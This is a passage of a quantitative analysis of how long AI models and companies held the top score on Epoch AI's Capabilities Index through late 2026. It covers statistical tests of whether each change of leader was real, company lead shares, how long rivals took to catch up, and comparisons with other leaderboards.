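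Gemini 2.5 Pro raises a similar problem because it has two possible release dates. Google DeepMind released an experimental version on 25 March 2025 and a preview version on 31 March. Lee's figure of 98 days for o1 fits the earlier date, but Epoch AI uses the later one in its September data. With the later date, o1's lead would be 104 days, the only one since GPT-4's to exceed 100, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's would shrink from 22 days to 16.

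Neither correction affects the median. Even with both, the middle lead is still GPT-5.4 Pro's 49 days.

### From July to December 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, but neither took the lead in Epoch AI's September data, which include releases up to 13 August. Claude Fable 5 led with 162.5, followed by GPT-5.5 Pro with 161.7, Claude Opus 5 with 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 161.1. No other model in the data scored within three points of Claude Fable 5.

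The later scores below come from several refits, so small differences between months can be misleading.

| Model | Company | Released in 2026 | Score | Place at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 9 July | 161.1 (1 September) | never led |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 24 July | 161.6 (1 September) | never led |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | probably late August or early September | 164 (September), 166 (October) | led until GPT-6 Astra |
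| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September | 166 (September), 169 (October) | led until 9 November |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | by 23 October | 169 (October) | tied with GPT-6 Astra |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November | 174 (November) | took the lead |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | by 17 November | – | in the top two with Claude Fable 5.2 |

Claude Fable 5.1 ended the quiet period. It doesn't appear in the data from 1 September, which suggests that Anthropic released it in the second half of August or later. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, compared it with GPT-6 Astra on the day GPT-6 Astra launched, so Claude Fable 5.1 was already out by then. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, dates that launch to September on its page *GPT-6 Astra*. Claude Fable 5.1 therefore probably led for a month at most, and perhaps for only a few days.

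GPT-6 Astra had two possible release dates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that a limited set of organizations would get the model at launch and paying ChatGPT users would get it over the next few days. The gap was longer for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon, which, according to Mantell and Stewart, reached partners on 30 September and the public on 13 October. Argon scored 166, three points below the top score, so the choice of date doesn't change the list of leaders, though a two-week gap would matter for a model that did take the lead.

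Between Lee's September analysis and 23 October, refits raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 166 to 169 and Claude Fable 5.1's from 164 to 166, without changing their order.

By then, Claude Opus 5.5 had tied GPT-6 Astra at 169, and OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.1 Sol was one point behind. Under Lee's rule, a model takes the lead only by scoring higher than the current leader. The scores are rounded, so they don't show which of the two tied models was ahead. Bogaart and colleagues later named only GPT-6 Astra as the previous record holder, and on that basis Claude Opus 5.5 never led.

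Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174 on its release on 9 November. Its five-point jump was the largest since o1's in December 2024. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models, which rises by 14 points a year, predicted that a new leader at that time would score about 168. The 90% range was roughly 164 to 174, so Claude Fable 5.2 was at the top of it.

At 14 points a year, a five-point gain normally takes a little over four months, but OpenAI released a challenger, GPT-6.2 Astra, within eight days. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported its release on 17 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented Astra as the company's model for the hardest projects. Hong placed it alongside Claude Fable 5.2 at the top of the ECI.

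If GPT-6.2 Astra scores higher than Claude Fable 5.2, then Claude Fable 5.2 led for at most eight days, one of the shortest leads since GPT-4's. Otherwise, Claude Fable 5.2 was still in the lead on 5 December, after 26 days.

### Does the median still hold?

Some of the recent dates are approximate, but finding the median only requires knowing whether each lead lasted more or less than about seven weeks.

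In the September data, Claude Fable 5 took the lead on 9 June. If that date is right, GPT-5.5 Pro had led for 47 days, and Claude Fable 5 went on to lead for at least 65, assuming that its successor came out after 13 August. Claude Fable 5.1 led only briefly. GPT-6 Astra was ahead by mid-September and stayed ahead until 9 November, a lead of at least about 55 days. On these dates, the four leads bring the total completed since GPT-4 to 19. Nine are shorter than 49 days and nine are longer, so the median is still exactly 49 days.

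In the July order, GPT-5.5 Pro stayed ahead of Claude Fable 5 and led until Claude Fable 5.1 arrived. It led for at least 112 days, the longest lead since GPT-4's. This order gives 18 completed leads, with a median length of 52 days.

If the tie with Claude Opus 5.5 counted as a change of leader, GPT-6 Astra's lead would split into two shorter ones, and the median lead would be between 42 and 49 days.

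Including the lead that Claude Fable 5.2 took in November can't change the median much either. If we leave that tie out, the median will be between 48 and 55 days, whether this lead lasted a week or goes on to last a year.

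## How many of the changes at the top were real?

About 13 or 14 of the 16 changes at the top from February 2024 to April 2026 were probably real, meaning that the new leader was truly more capable than the model it replaced. The change that ended GPT-4's lead is the least certain.

Epoch AI's tables can be used to test the limitations Lee acknowledged: small increases, refits and the lack of data from before 2023. They also show which models have no score, which matters most for GPT-4.

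### How likely was each new leader to be better?

In the July table, Claude 3 Opus scored one point higher than GPT-4. Its uncertainty interval, 124.5 to 131.9, lies entirely within GPT-4's, 121.4 to 133.4, so GPT-4 could easily have been the better model.

Epoch AI's tables don't include the draws from Barry's Bayesian method, but the intervals are enough for a rough estimate of the chance that a new model B is better than an old model A:

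$$P(B > A) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\rho\, s_A s_B}}\right)$$

- $d$ is B's score minus A's.
- $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard errors of the two scores. For a 90% interval, the standard error is about the interval's width divided by 3.29.
- $\rho$ is the correlation between the two errors. It is 0 if they are unrelated and close to 1 if both scores tend to be wrong in the same direction.
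- $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability, using the bell-shaped normal distribution.

In Epoch AI's September data, Claude 3 Opus is only 0.3 points ahead of GPT-4, and the standard errors of their scores are about 2.0 and 2.8. The chance that Claude 3 Opus was better is 54% if the errors are uncorrelated and 60% if their correlation is 0.9. The gap is larger in the July table, which raises these chances to 60% and 71%.

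The same calculation for every change through April 2026, using the September data, gives these results.

| New leader | Model it replaced | Jump | Chance it was better, unrelated errors | Chance it was better, correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | 0.3 | 54% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | Claude 3 Opus | 1.1 | 66% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo | 1.2 | 67% | 92% |
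| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 1.2 | 73% | 73% |
| o1-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.6 | over 99% | over 99% |
| o1 | o1-mini | 6.0 | over 99% | over 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | o1 | 2.0 | 88% | over 99% |
| o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.4 | 92% | over 99% |
| o3-pro | o3 | 0.5 | 59% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | o3-pro | 2.5 | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-5 Pro | GPT-5 | 0.3 | 60% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 Pro | 2.8 | 96% | over 99% |
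| GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 88% | over 99% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | GPT-5.2 Pro | 1.2 | 70% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | GPT-5.3 Codex | 2.3 | 84% | over 99% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro | 3.2 | 91% | over 99% |

The chances add up to an expected 12.8 real changes if errors are unrelated and 14.3 if they are strongly shared. The correlation between errors doesn't affect the rows with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-5, because those two models anchor the scale and have no interval in the September data.

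These percentages are approximate because they are based on a normal distribution, which is symmetric, while several of the intervals are lopsided. GPT-4 Turbo's, for example, extends 4.6 points below its score but only 1.2 above it.

In the column for unrelated errors, three changes have close to a 50% chance of being real. Two of them are o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, which OpenAI built as enhanced versions of o3 and GPT-5, the models they replaced at the top, so it would be surprising if they were worse. The index doesn't reflect this because it uses only test scores. There is no similar evidence on whether Claude 3 Opus, the third, was better than GPT-4.

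If Claude 3 Opus wasn't better than GPT-4, then GPT-4 kept the lead until OpenAI released the April version of GPT-4 Turbo, for a total of 392 days instead of 352.

These doubts affect the median much less. Removing the three weakest changes raises the median lead since GPT-4 from 49 days to only 52 or 53, because most of the short leads ended with larger jumps.

### Requiring a clear gap

Lee expected that "several lead periods would lengthen moderately" if he had counted only statistically significant changes. How much they lengthen depends on what counts as significant.

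Under one simple test, a model becomes the new leader only if the bottom of its interval is above the top of the current leader's. In the July table, the top of GPT-4's interval is 133.4. The first model to clear that is o1-mini, whose interval starts at 133.7, so GPT-4's lead lasts 548 days, or 18 months.

The next model to pass is Gemini 2.5 Pro. The interval for o1 overlaps o1-mini's by about a point, so o1 does not pass. Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval extends up to 151.6, which rules out o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 Pro passes in December 2025 and no model passes after that, so only three of the 16 changes pass in total.

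This test is too strict. It would have kept GPT-5.2 Pro in the lead in June 2026, even though GPT-5.5 Pro scored 6.6 points higher. Based on the September intervals, the chance that GPT-5.5 Pro was better is over 99%.

Part of the problem is that requiring separate intervals is a stricter test than it seems. If two models have 90% intervals of the same width and unrelated errors, the intervals separate only when there is about a 99% chance that the higher-scoring model is better.

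The test also doesn't account for errors that two models share, which hardly affect the comparison between them. The July intervals seem to contain a lot of shared error. GPT-5's interval runs from 147.3 to 156.3, although Epoch AI fixes its score at exactly 150. The interval therefore can't measure uncertainty in that score, and more likely reflects uncertainty about the scale as a whole. The other leaders' intervals around that time have nearly the same shape, reaching about three points below the score and six or seven above it.

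Another flaw is that a poorly measured leader is harder to replace. GPT-4 keeps its lead for 18 months partly because its interval reaches 7.5 points above its score. With less data on GPT-4, its interval would probably have been wider and its lead longer.

The September data have narrower intervals for most models, and six changes pass the same test: o1-mini, o1, o3, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. GPT-4's lead is again 548 days, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fixed score of 130 is just below the top of GPT-4's interval, 130.06. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cleared it, GPT-4's lead would have been 464 days.

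A more reasonable rule is to accept a new leader once there is at least a 90% chance that it is better than the last accepted one. Small gains can then add up. If errors are unrelated, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o each fall short of 90% against GPT-4, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet reaches 91%.

The table compares the rules. It counts changes through June 2026, and the medians cover completed leads after GPT-4's.

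| Rule | Scores used | Changes | GPT-4's lead (days) | Median lead since (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any increase (Lee's rule) | July | 16 | 352 | 49 |
| 90% chance of being better, correlation of 0.9 | September | 11 | 426 | 76 |
| 90% chance of being better, unrelated errors | September | 8 | 464 | 96 |
| Separate intervals | September | 6 | 548 | 107 |
| Separate intervals | July | 3 | 548 | 228 |

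The last median comes from only two completed leads, of 194 and 261 days.

Lee's "moderately" fairly describes the effect of the 90% rule, which lengthens the median lead from seven weeks to between 11 and 14 weeks and GPT-4's lead by two to four months. The word understates the effect of the test on the July intervals, which makes the typical lead more than four times as long.

Under each of these stricter rules, at least one model after GPT-4 led for more than 100 days. Lee's finding that no later lead lasted 100 days holds only if every small increase counts. GPT-4's lead is still much longer than later ones. Under the 90% rule with unrelated errors, the second-longest lead is o1's at 120 days, about a quarter of GPT-4's.

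### What happens when Epoch AI recalculates the scores

Lee wrote that the scores can fluctuate slightly over time, though "rarely enough to significantly shuffle model rankings."

That is true of most older models. An Epoch AI analysis of how fast the top score is rising includes a table of scores from December 2025. Eleven of the later table's leaders, not counting the two anchors, appear in it, and their scores changed by a median of 0.3 points between December and July.

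The scores of new models changed more. GPT-5.2, released on 11 December 2025, had gained 1.7 points by July, while Gemini 3 Flash, released on 17 December, had lost 2.2. The top model is usually new, and its lead over the next model is often a point or less, so refits are most likely to change the order at the top, where Lee's study depends on it being stable.

Two pairs of models show how this happened.

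| Scores from | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 154.0 | 152.0 | – | – |
| June 2026 | – | – | 160 | 161 |
| July 2026 | 153.4 | 153.8 | 161.3 | 161.0 |
| September 2026 | 153.1 | 153.3 | 161.7 | 162.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro led the December table, two points ahead of GPT-5.2. By July, GPT-5.2 had edged past it, and Epoch AI had added GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored higher than both. The index still showed Gemini 3 Pro in first place in late December, but in Lee's list it lost the lead on 11 December, after 23 days.

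Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro changed places twice in about three months. The June scores are the ones that ProPakistani reported.

Based on the September intervals, the chance that Claude Fable 5 was better than GPT-5.5 Pro is 61% if the errors in their scores are unrelated and 82% if the errors have a correlation of 0.9. If Claude Fable 5 was better, GPT-5.5 Pro led for 47 days; otherwise, it led for at least 112.

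ProPakistani also reported that Anthropic had suspended access to Claude Fable 5 soon after launch, following a US government directive. Lee's rule starts a lead on the day of release and has no provision for a model its developer later withdraws. During the suspension, GPT-5.5 Pro was the best model customers could use, regardless of which model the index ranked first.

Changes in how Epoch AI groups versions of a model can matter even more than changes in scores. The December table has a single row for Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 132.3 and dated 24 May 2024. With that score and date, it would have led for 111 days under Lee's rule, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would never have led. The July table has separate rows for a May version, which scored 127.1, and a September version, which scored 132.7. The December row seems to combine the later version's score with the earlier version's date.

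The December table also dates Gemini 2.5 Pro to 9 April 2025, about two weeks after the date Lee used. With the later date, o1 led for 113 days and Gemini 2.5 Pro for only seven.

Despite these differences, the December and July tables both show 11 completed leads between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the median lead is 55 days in each. Most of the errors shift time from one lead to a neighboring one, which leaves the median unchanged.

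There is no ranking from the time to compare with the early part of Lee's list. The statistical method behind the index dates from 2025, so nobody could have followed GPT-4's lead on the index as it happened.

### Models without a score

A model can't take the lead if it has no score. If an unscored model was better than the leader at the time, the leader held the lead for less time than Lee's list shows.

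The most important case is the first GPT-4 Turbo, from November 2023, which would have cut GPT-4's lead to 237 days if it was the better model. Its later score is 0.2 points below GPT-4's, so GPT-4's lead is counted as 352 days. But the September intervals imply a 44% to 48% chance that GPT-4 Turbo was the better model, depending on how far the errors are shared. The 352-day figure is therefore only slightly more likely to be right than a shorter one.

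The length of GPT-4's lead also depends on which date is used for GPT-4 Turbo. The September data list GPT-4 Turbo under 25 January 2024, the date of a second preview. If only that version was better than GPT-4, the lead lasted 317 days.

GPT-4's scores add to the doubt, because the June 2023 update scored four points below the original March version. OpenAI may have made the model worse at these tests, or the two versions may have taken different tests. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the index includes older benchmarks with scores that developers reported themselves. If such scores inflated the March version's result, its true level could be closer to the June version's, and GPT-4 Turbo would then have passed it by a clear margin.

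Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra is missing from both the December and July tables, although both include the smaller Gemini 1.0 Pro. Google released Ultra in early February 2024, about three weeks before the date Epoch AI uses for Claude 3 Opus. Even if Ultra was better than GPT-4, it would have shortened GPT-4's lead by only about three weeks.

The first version of Gemini 1.5 Pro is a stronger candidate. The July table dates it to 15 February 2024 but gives it no score. The May 2024 version scored 127.1, higher than both GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. If the February version was equally good, GPT-4's lead ended after 338 days, and Claude 3 Opus never led.

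Scores are also missing for later models that might have taken the lead. OpenAI's o1-pro, an enhanced version of o1, is dated 19 March 2025 and has no score. If it was better than o1, o1's lead lasted 92 days instead of 98. If it also beat Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out six days later, Gemini 2.5 Pro never took the lead. A preview of Gemini 3 Deep Think, dated 12 February 2026, also has no score. It could have ended GPT-5.3 Codex's lead after a week.

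These missing models mostly cast doubt on individual entries in the list. A missing model can only shorten GPT-4's time in the lead, while a stricter rule for accepting new leaders, to account for uncertain scores, lengthens it.

### Was GPT-4's lead unusual for its time?

Lee thought earlier leads of that length were unlikely, but Epoch AI's December 2025 table, which includes several models from 2021 and 2022, suggests otherwise.

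In that table, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 has a score of 118.6 and a date of 15 March 2022. The first model to beat it was GPT-4, so on those figures GPT-3.5 led for 364 days, 12 more than GPT-4 did. The closest model from the intervening year was Google's PaLM, which scored 114.6. Google never released the version of PaLM in the table.

But the date may be wrong. The July table lists two versions of GPT-3.5 without scores, one from 15 March 2022 and one from 28 November 2022. If the December row combined them, as seems to have happened with Gemini 1.5 Pro, the score could belong to the November version. That version would have led for only 106 days before GPT-4 overtook it, and the table wouldn't show how long its predecessor had led.

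GPT-3.5's interval is also 18 points wide, from 104.3 to 122.2. This evidence is weak, but it leaves open whether GPT-4's long lead was an exception or the last in a period of long leads.

### Which parts of the finding survive?

GPT-4 led for longer than any model since, whichever rule or set of scores we use. Even the shortest plausible figure, 237 days, is more than twice as long as any other lead in Lee's list. The exact length is much less certain. It could be from eight months, if the first GPT-4 Turbo was better, to 15 months or more, if a new leader has to be clearly better than the old one.

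The typical lead of about seven weeks is a sound measure of how often the top score changes, but 11 to 14 weeks is a better estimate of how often a clearly better model appears.

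## Do companies lose the lead as quickly as models do?

OpenAI has usually kept the lead for months at a time, even though its individual models lost it within weeks. The leading model changed 16 times from February 2024 to June 2026. Eight times the new leader came from a different company, and the other eight times OpenAI replaced one of its own models. No rival kept the lead for longer than 12 weeks in that period.

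### The same leaders, grouped by company

A company lead is an unbroken run of days in which every leading model comes from the same company. The table adds up the model leads in Epoch AI's July data. The totals are calculated from its scores and release dates, and Epoch AI did not publish them.

| Company | Took the lead | Lost the lead | Leading models | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 29 February 2024 | 1 | 352 |
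| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 9 April 2024 | 1 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 20 June 2024 | 2 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 1 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 25 March 2025 | 2 | 194 |
| Google DeepMind | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 1 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 4 | 216 |
| Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 1 | 23 |
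| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | still leading on 16 June 2026 | 4 | at least 187 |

For example, the 216 days in 2025 are the leads of o3 (55 days), o3-pro (58), GPT-5 (61) and GPT-5 Pro (42) added together.

The lead changed companies only when a rival took it from OpenAI or OpenAI took it back. Anthropic and Google DeepMind never took the lead from each other, and neither replaced its own leading model with a newer one.

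The seven company leads that began and ended after GPT-4's lasted a median of 72 days, compared with 49 for models, but most were much shorter or much longer than that. The four leads by OpenAI's rivals lasted 22, 23, 40 and 84 days, while three of OpenAI's four lasted more than six months.

OpenAI led for 669 days (72 + 194 + 216 + 187), or 80% of the 838 days between 29 February 2024, when GPT-4 lost the lead, and 16 June 2026, the date of the newest model in the July data. Anthropic led for 124 days (15%) and Google DeepMind for 45 (5%).

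On an average day in that period, the leading company was partway through a run in the lead that lasted about 160 days, compared with 62 days for the leading model.

### How often OpenAI overtook itself

Some model leads were short because OpenAI surpassed its own models. Between the release of OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro that November, no rival scored higher than o3, although xAI's Grok 4 tied it. If OpenAI had released nothing else in that period, o3 would have led for 216 days. Instead, three further OpenAI releases split the period into four leads of 42 to 61 days.

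At other times OpenAI needed the new release to stay ahead. Without o1, which replaced o1-mini as the leading model in December 2024, OpenAI would have lost the lead on 20 January 2025 to DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek-R1 scored about 140, three points more than o1-mini.

One might suspect that OpenAI's 80% share depends on its "pro" models, but it only falls to 78% if we leave them out.

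The share also holds up if we ignore small and doubtful gains. With unrelated errors, the rule that requires a 90% chance of being better leaves four changes of company instead of eight:

- OpenAI leads for 464 days, until Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024.
- Anthropic leads for 84 days, until o1-mini.
- OpenAI leads for 432 days, until Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.
- Google DeepMind leads for 79 days, until GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026.

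OpenAI's share of the same 838 days is then 81%. If the errors are strongly shared, the rule removes all of Anthropic's leads and raises OpenAI's share to 95%. The 95% figure deserves less weight because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score is fixed, so shared errors can't strengthen the case for its lead as they do for other models.

### From June to December 2026

OpenAI's record since June depends on whether GPT-5.5 Pro or Claude Fable 5 was the better model, and Epoch AI's September data rank the two differently from the July data.

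If Claude Fable 5 was better than OpenAI's best model, OpenAI's lead as a company ended on 9 June after 180 days. ProPakistani described this as Anthropic's first lead in over a year, and by release dates it had been 21 months.

Anthropic then replaced its own leading model with Claude Fable 5.1, something only OpenAI had done before. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 2 September, according to the Chinese news report *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* (李, 2026). GPT-6 Astra came out about a day later, ending Anthropic's lead after 86 days. OpenAI led for the next 67 days, until Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November.

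If GPT-5.5 Pro was the better model, OpenAI held the lead for 265 days, until 2 September. Anthropic then led for about a day before GPT-6 Astra overtook it.

It is also unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra overtook Claude Fable 5.2 in November. On Artificial Analysis's index, GPT-6.2 Astra came second to Claude Fable 5.2, which is weak evidence that Anthropic still leads.

These two uncertainties give four possible figures for OpenAI's share of the 1,010 days from 29 February 2024 to 5 December 2026.

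| | Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June | GPT-5.5 Pro led until September |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 still leads | 72% | 81% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra took the lead on 17 November | 74% | 82% |

OpenAI dominates over the long run in all four cases, but the recent results vary between them, with Anthropic leading for between 9 and 112 of the 179 days from 9 June. The median company lead since GPT-4's lasted between 67 and 78 days.

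### Turning points into months

Rank shows who is ahead but not by how much. A company in second place could be a week behind or a year behind.

The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so we can express a gap in points as time:

$$\text{months behind} = 12 \times \frac{\text{gap in points}}{14}$$

The best score now rises by one point about every 26 days. Before reasoning models, it rose by six points a year, or one point every two months. Claude 2's six-point deficit to GPT-4 in 2023 therefore amounted to about a year of progress, while the same deficit today would amount to about five months.

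The next table applies the formula to the best model from each of eight companies in the September data, which include releases up to 13 August 2026. Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek are Chinese, and the rest are American.

| Company | Best model | Score | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
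| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 |

Anthropic and OpenAI were about three weeks apart, and no other company was within four months of the lead. The order from third place down is uncertain because most of these scores have a margin of error of two or three points.

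The gaps can close quickly. By October, Gemini 4 Argon had brought Google DeepMind to within three points of the top score, a gap of about two and a half months. Mantell and Stewart wrote that this was the closest Google had come to the top since Gemini 3.1 Pro in February.

### How long rivals take to catch up

We can also measure distance by counting the days until a rival reaches a leader's score, which doesn't assume a steady trend. Epoch AI's September data give these waits for some of OpenAI's leading models. The last two figures for Google DeepMind use Gemini 4 Argon's public release on 13 October.

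| OpenAI model | Released | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Any Chinese company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 156 days | 98 days | 220 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | 222 days | 216 days | 286 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 182 days | 103 days | 243 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 126 days | 245 days | 217 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 96 days | 222 days | over 161 days |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 47 days | 173 days | over 112 days |

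Anthropic took more than seven months to match OpenAI's o3 but less than seven weeks to match GPT-5.5 Pro. Google DeepMind fell behind after overtaking OpenAI in November 2025, and needed more than seven months to match GPT-5.4 Pro. A list of leaders doesn't show these changes, because neither company led at any point between December 2025 and early June 2026.

Near misses can distort these counts. Claude Opus 4.5 fell 0.03 points short of GPT-5, and counting it as a match would cut Anthropic's wait from 182 days to 109. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed GPT-5.2 Pro by half a point, and counting that as a match would cut Google DeepMind's wait from 245 days to 70. With such corrections, the trend for Anthropic still holds, and Google DeepMind's wait to match GPT-5.4 Pro is still long.

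### Chinese and open-weight models

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Measuring how long Chinese models took to match each leader in the September data gives nearly the same result. By mid-August 2026, they had matched 15 leaders, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.3 Codex, after an average of seven months. The shortest wait was about four months. The longest was 18 months, for GPT-4, which no Chinese model matched until Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B in September 2024. Without GPT-4, the average is a little over six months.

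Epoch AI's maximum of 14 months probably also refers to GPT-4. DeepSeek-V2 came out almost 14 months after GPT-4 and scores 1.6 points lower in the September data, so a slightly different refit could have given the two models the same score.

The waits for models released since 2025 range from four months to more than nine, with no clear trend. Chinese companies have kept pace with the American frontier in this period but have not gained on it much.

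Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models. Epoch AI reported that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. It put the average gap at eight points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Those two figures are hard to reconcile. At 14 points a year, eight points take nearly seven months to gain, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro in April 2026, about eight months after GPT-5's release and six months after GPT-5 Pro's.

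The four-month lag may be so short because Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as having caught up once the margins of error overlapped. Either way, the eight-point gap is easier to interpret, and it suggests that open-weight models were more than four months behind.

The lag can also differ by subject. Epoch AI has a separate version of the index for cybersecurity, which Lee and Barry used in October to estimate the lag of open-weight models, according to a summary by Mantell and Stewart. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. That was between the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), so Lee and Barry put the lag at six to seven months.

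This method looks back to find when closed models had a similar score, so it doesn't need a rate for converting points into months. The best closed models scored 171, 11 points above GLM-5.3, which would be a lag of more than nine months at the general rate of 14 points a year. But cybersecurity scores rose much faster than the general rate, from 157 for GPT-5.4 in March to 171 for GPT-6 Astra in September. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests, so the lag this method gives is approximate.

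### Stronger models outside the ranking

Lee's count starts when a model comes out, so a company can have the most capable model for months without leading the index.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, 117 days after announcing it. Under Lee's rule, no model since GPT-4 has held the lead for that long. During the wait, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place with a score two points below o3's. If the version OpenAI announced was as good as the one it released, Google DeepMind's 22-day lead was only a lead among released models. Counting o3 from its announcement would give OpenAI an unbroken lead of 432 days.

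Anthropic was in a similar position in 2026. In April it announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. According to *The Epoch Brief* of 8 July, partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing program had been using the model to find and fix bugs before its public release.

OpenAI led the general index throughout that spring. Claude Mythos Preview had no general score in the July data, so we can't tell whether it would have taken the lead. But it scored 165 on the cybersecurity index, three points more than GPT-5.5. Anthropic may therefore have had the strongest model for cybersecurity while OpenAI had the strongest one that customers could buy.

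Restricted models can have large effects. The same newsletter reported that 21 notable organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI considered AI the likely cause of the increase, though the timing doesn't prove that Claude Mythos Preview found the vulnerabilities.

In a more recent example, *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reported on 7 November that a research system had used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing. GPT-6 Astra still led the index at the time. The unreleased model may have been Claude Fable 5.2, which came out two days later.

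A model with limited access isn't always more capable than a widely available one. Linford (2026) reported in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to paying customers, it reserved a version without the same safeguards for vetted groups. That version has the same underlying abilities but can help with work that Fable's safeguards block.

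Counting o3 from its announcement would raise OpenAI's share of days in the lead up to June 2026 from 80% to 82%. If Claude Mythos Preview was the best model overall from the start of April, the share could fall to 71%. These are the two clearest cases, but companies don't announce every model they use internally, so the true range could be wider.

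## Do other rankings show the same turnover?

Leads are also short on other rankings, though the leader is often a different model. On Arena, which ranks models by people's votes, models hold first place for about 35 days on average. On METR's time horizon, the 2025 leaders held first place for a median of 51 days, close to the seven weeks on the ECI.

Visitors to Arena type in a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into chess-style ratings. These ratings reflect what people like in an answer as well as whether it is correct. Epoch AI leaves such ratings out of the ECI because its formula uses scores between 0 and 1, so Arena is a separate source of evidence.

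The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is closer to the ECI. It averages results from a set of tests that the firm runs itself.

METR's time horizon is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that a model completes half the time. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

### Who was in first place?

| Date | ECI | Arena | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
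| Early April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Late November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro or Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5 | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 (agent board) | – |

Arena and the ECI disagreed most sharply in March 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, gives each company's best Arena rating that month: Anthropic 1,503, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. OpenAI was fourth on Arena but led the ECI, where its GPT-5.4 Pro was more than three points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

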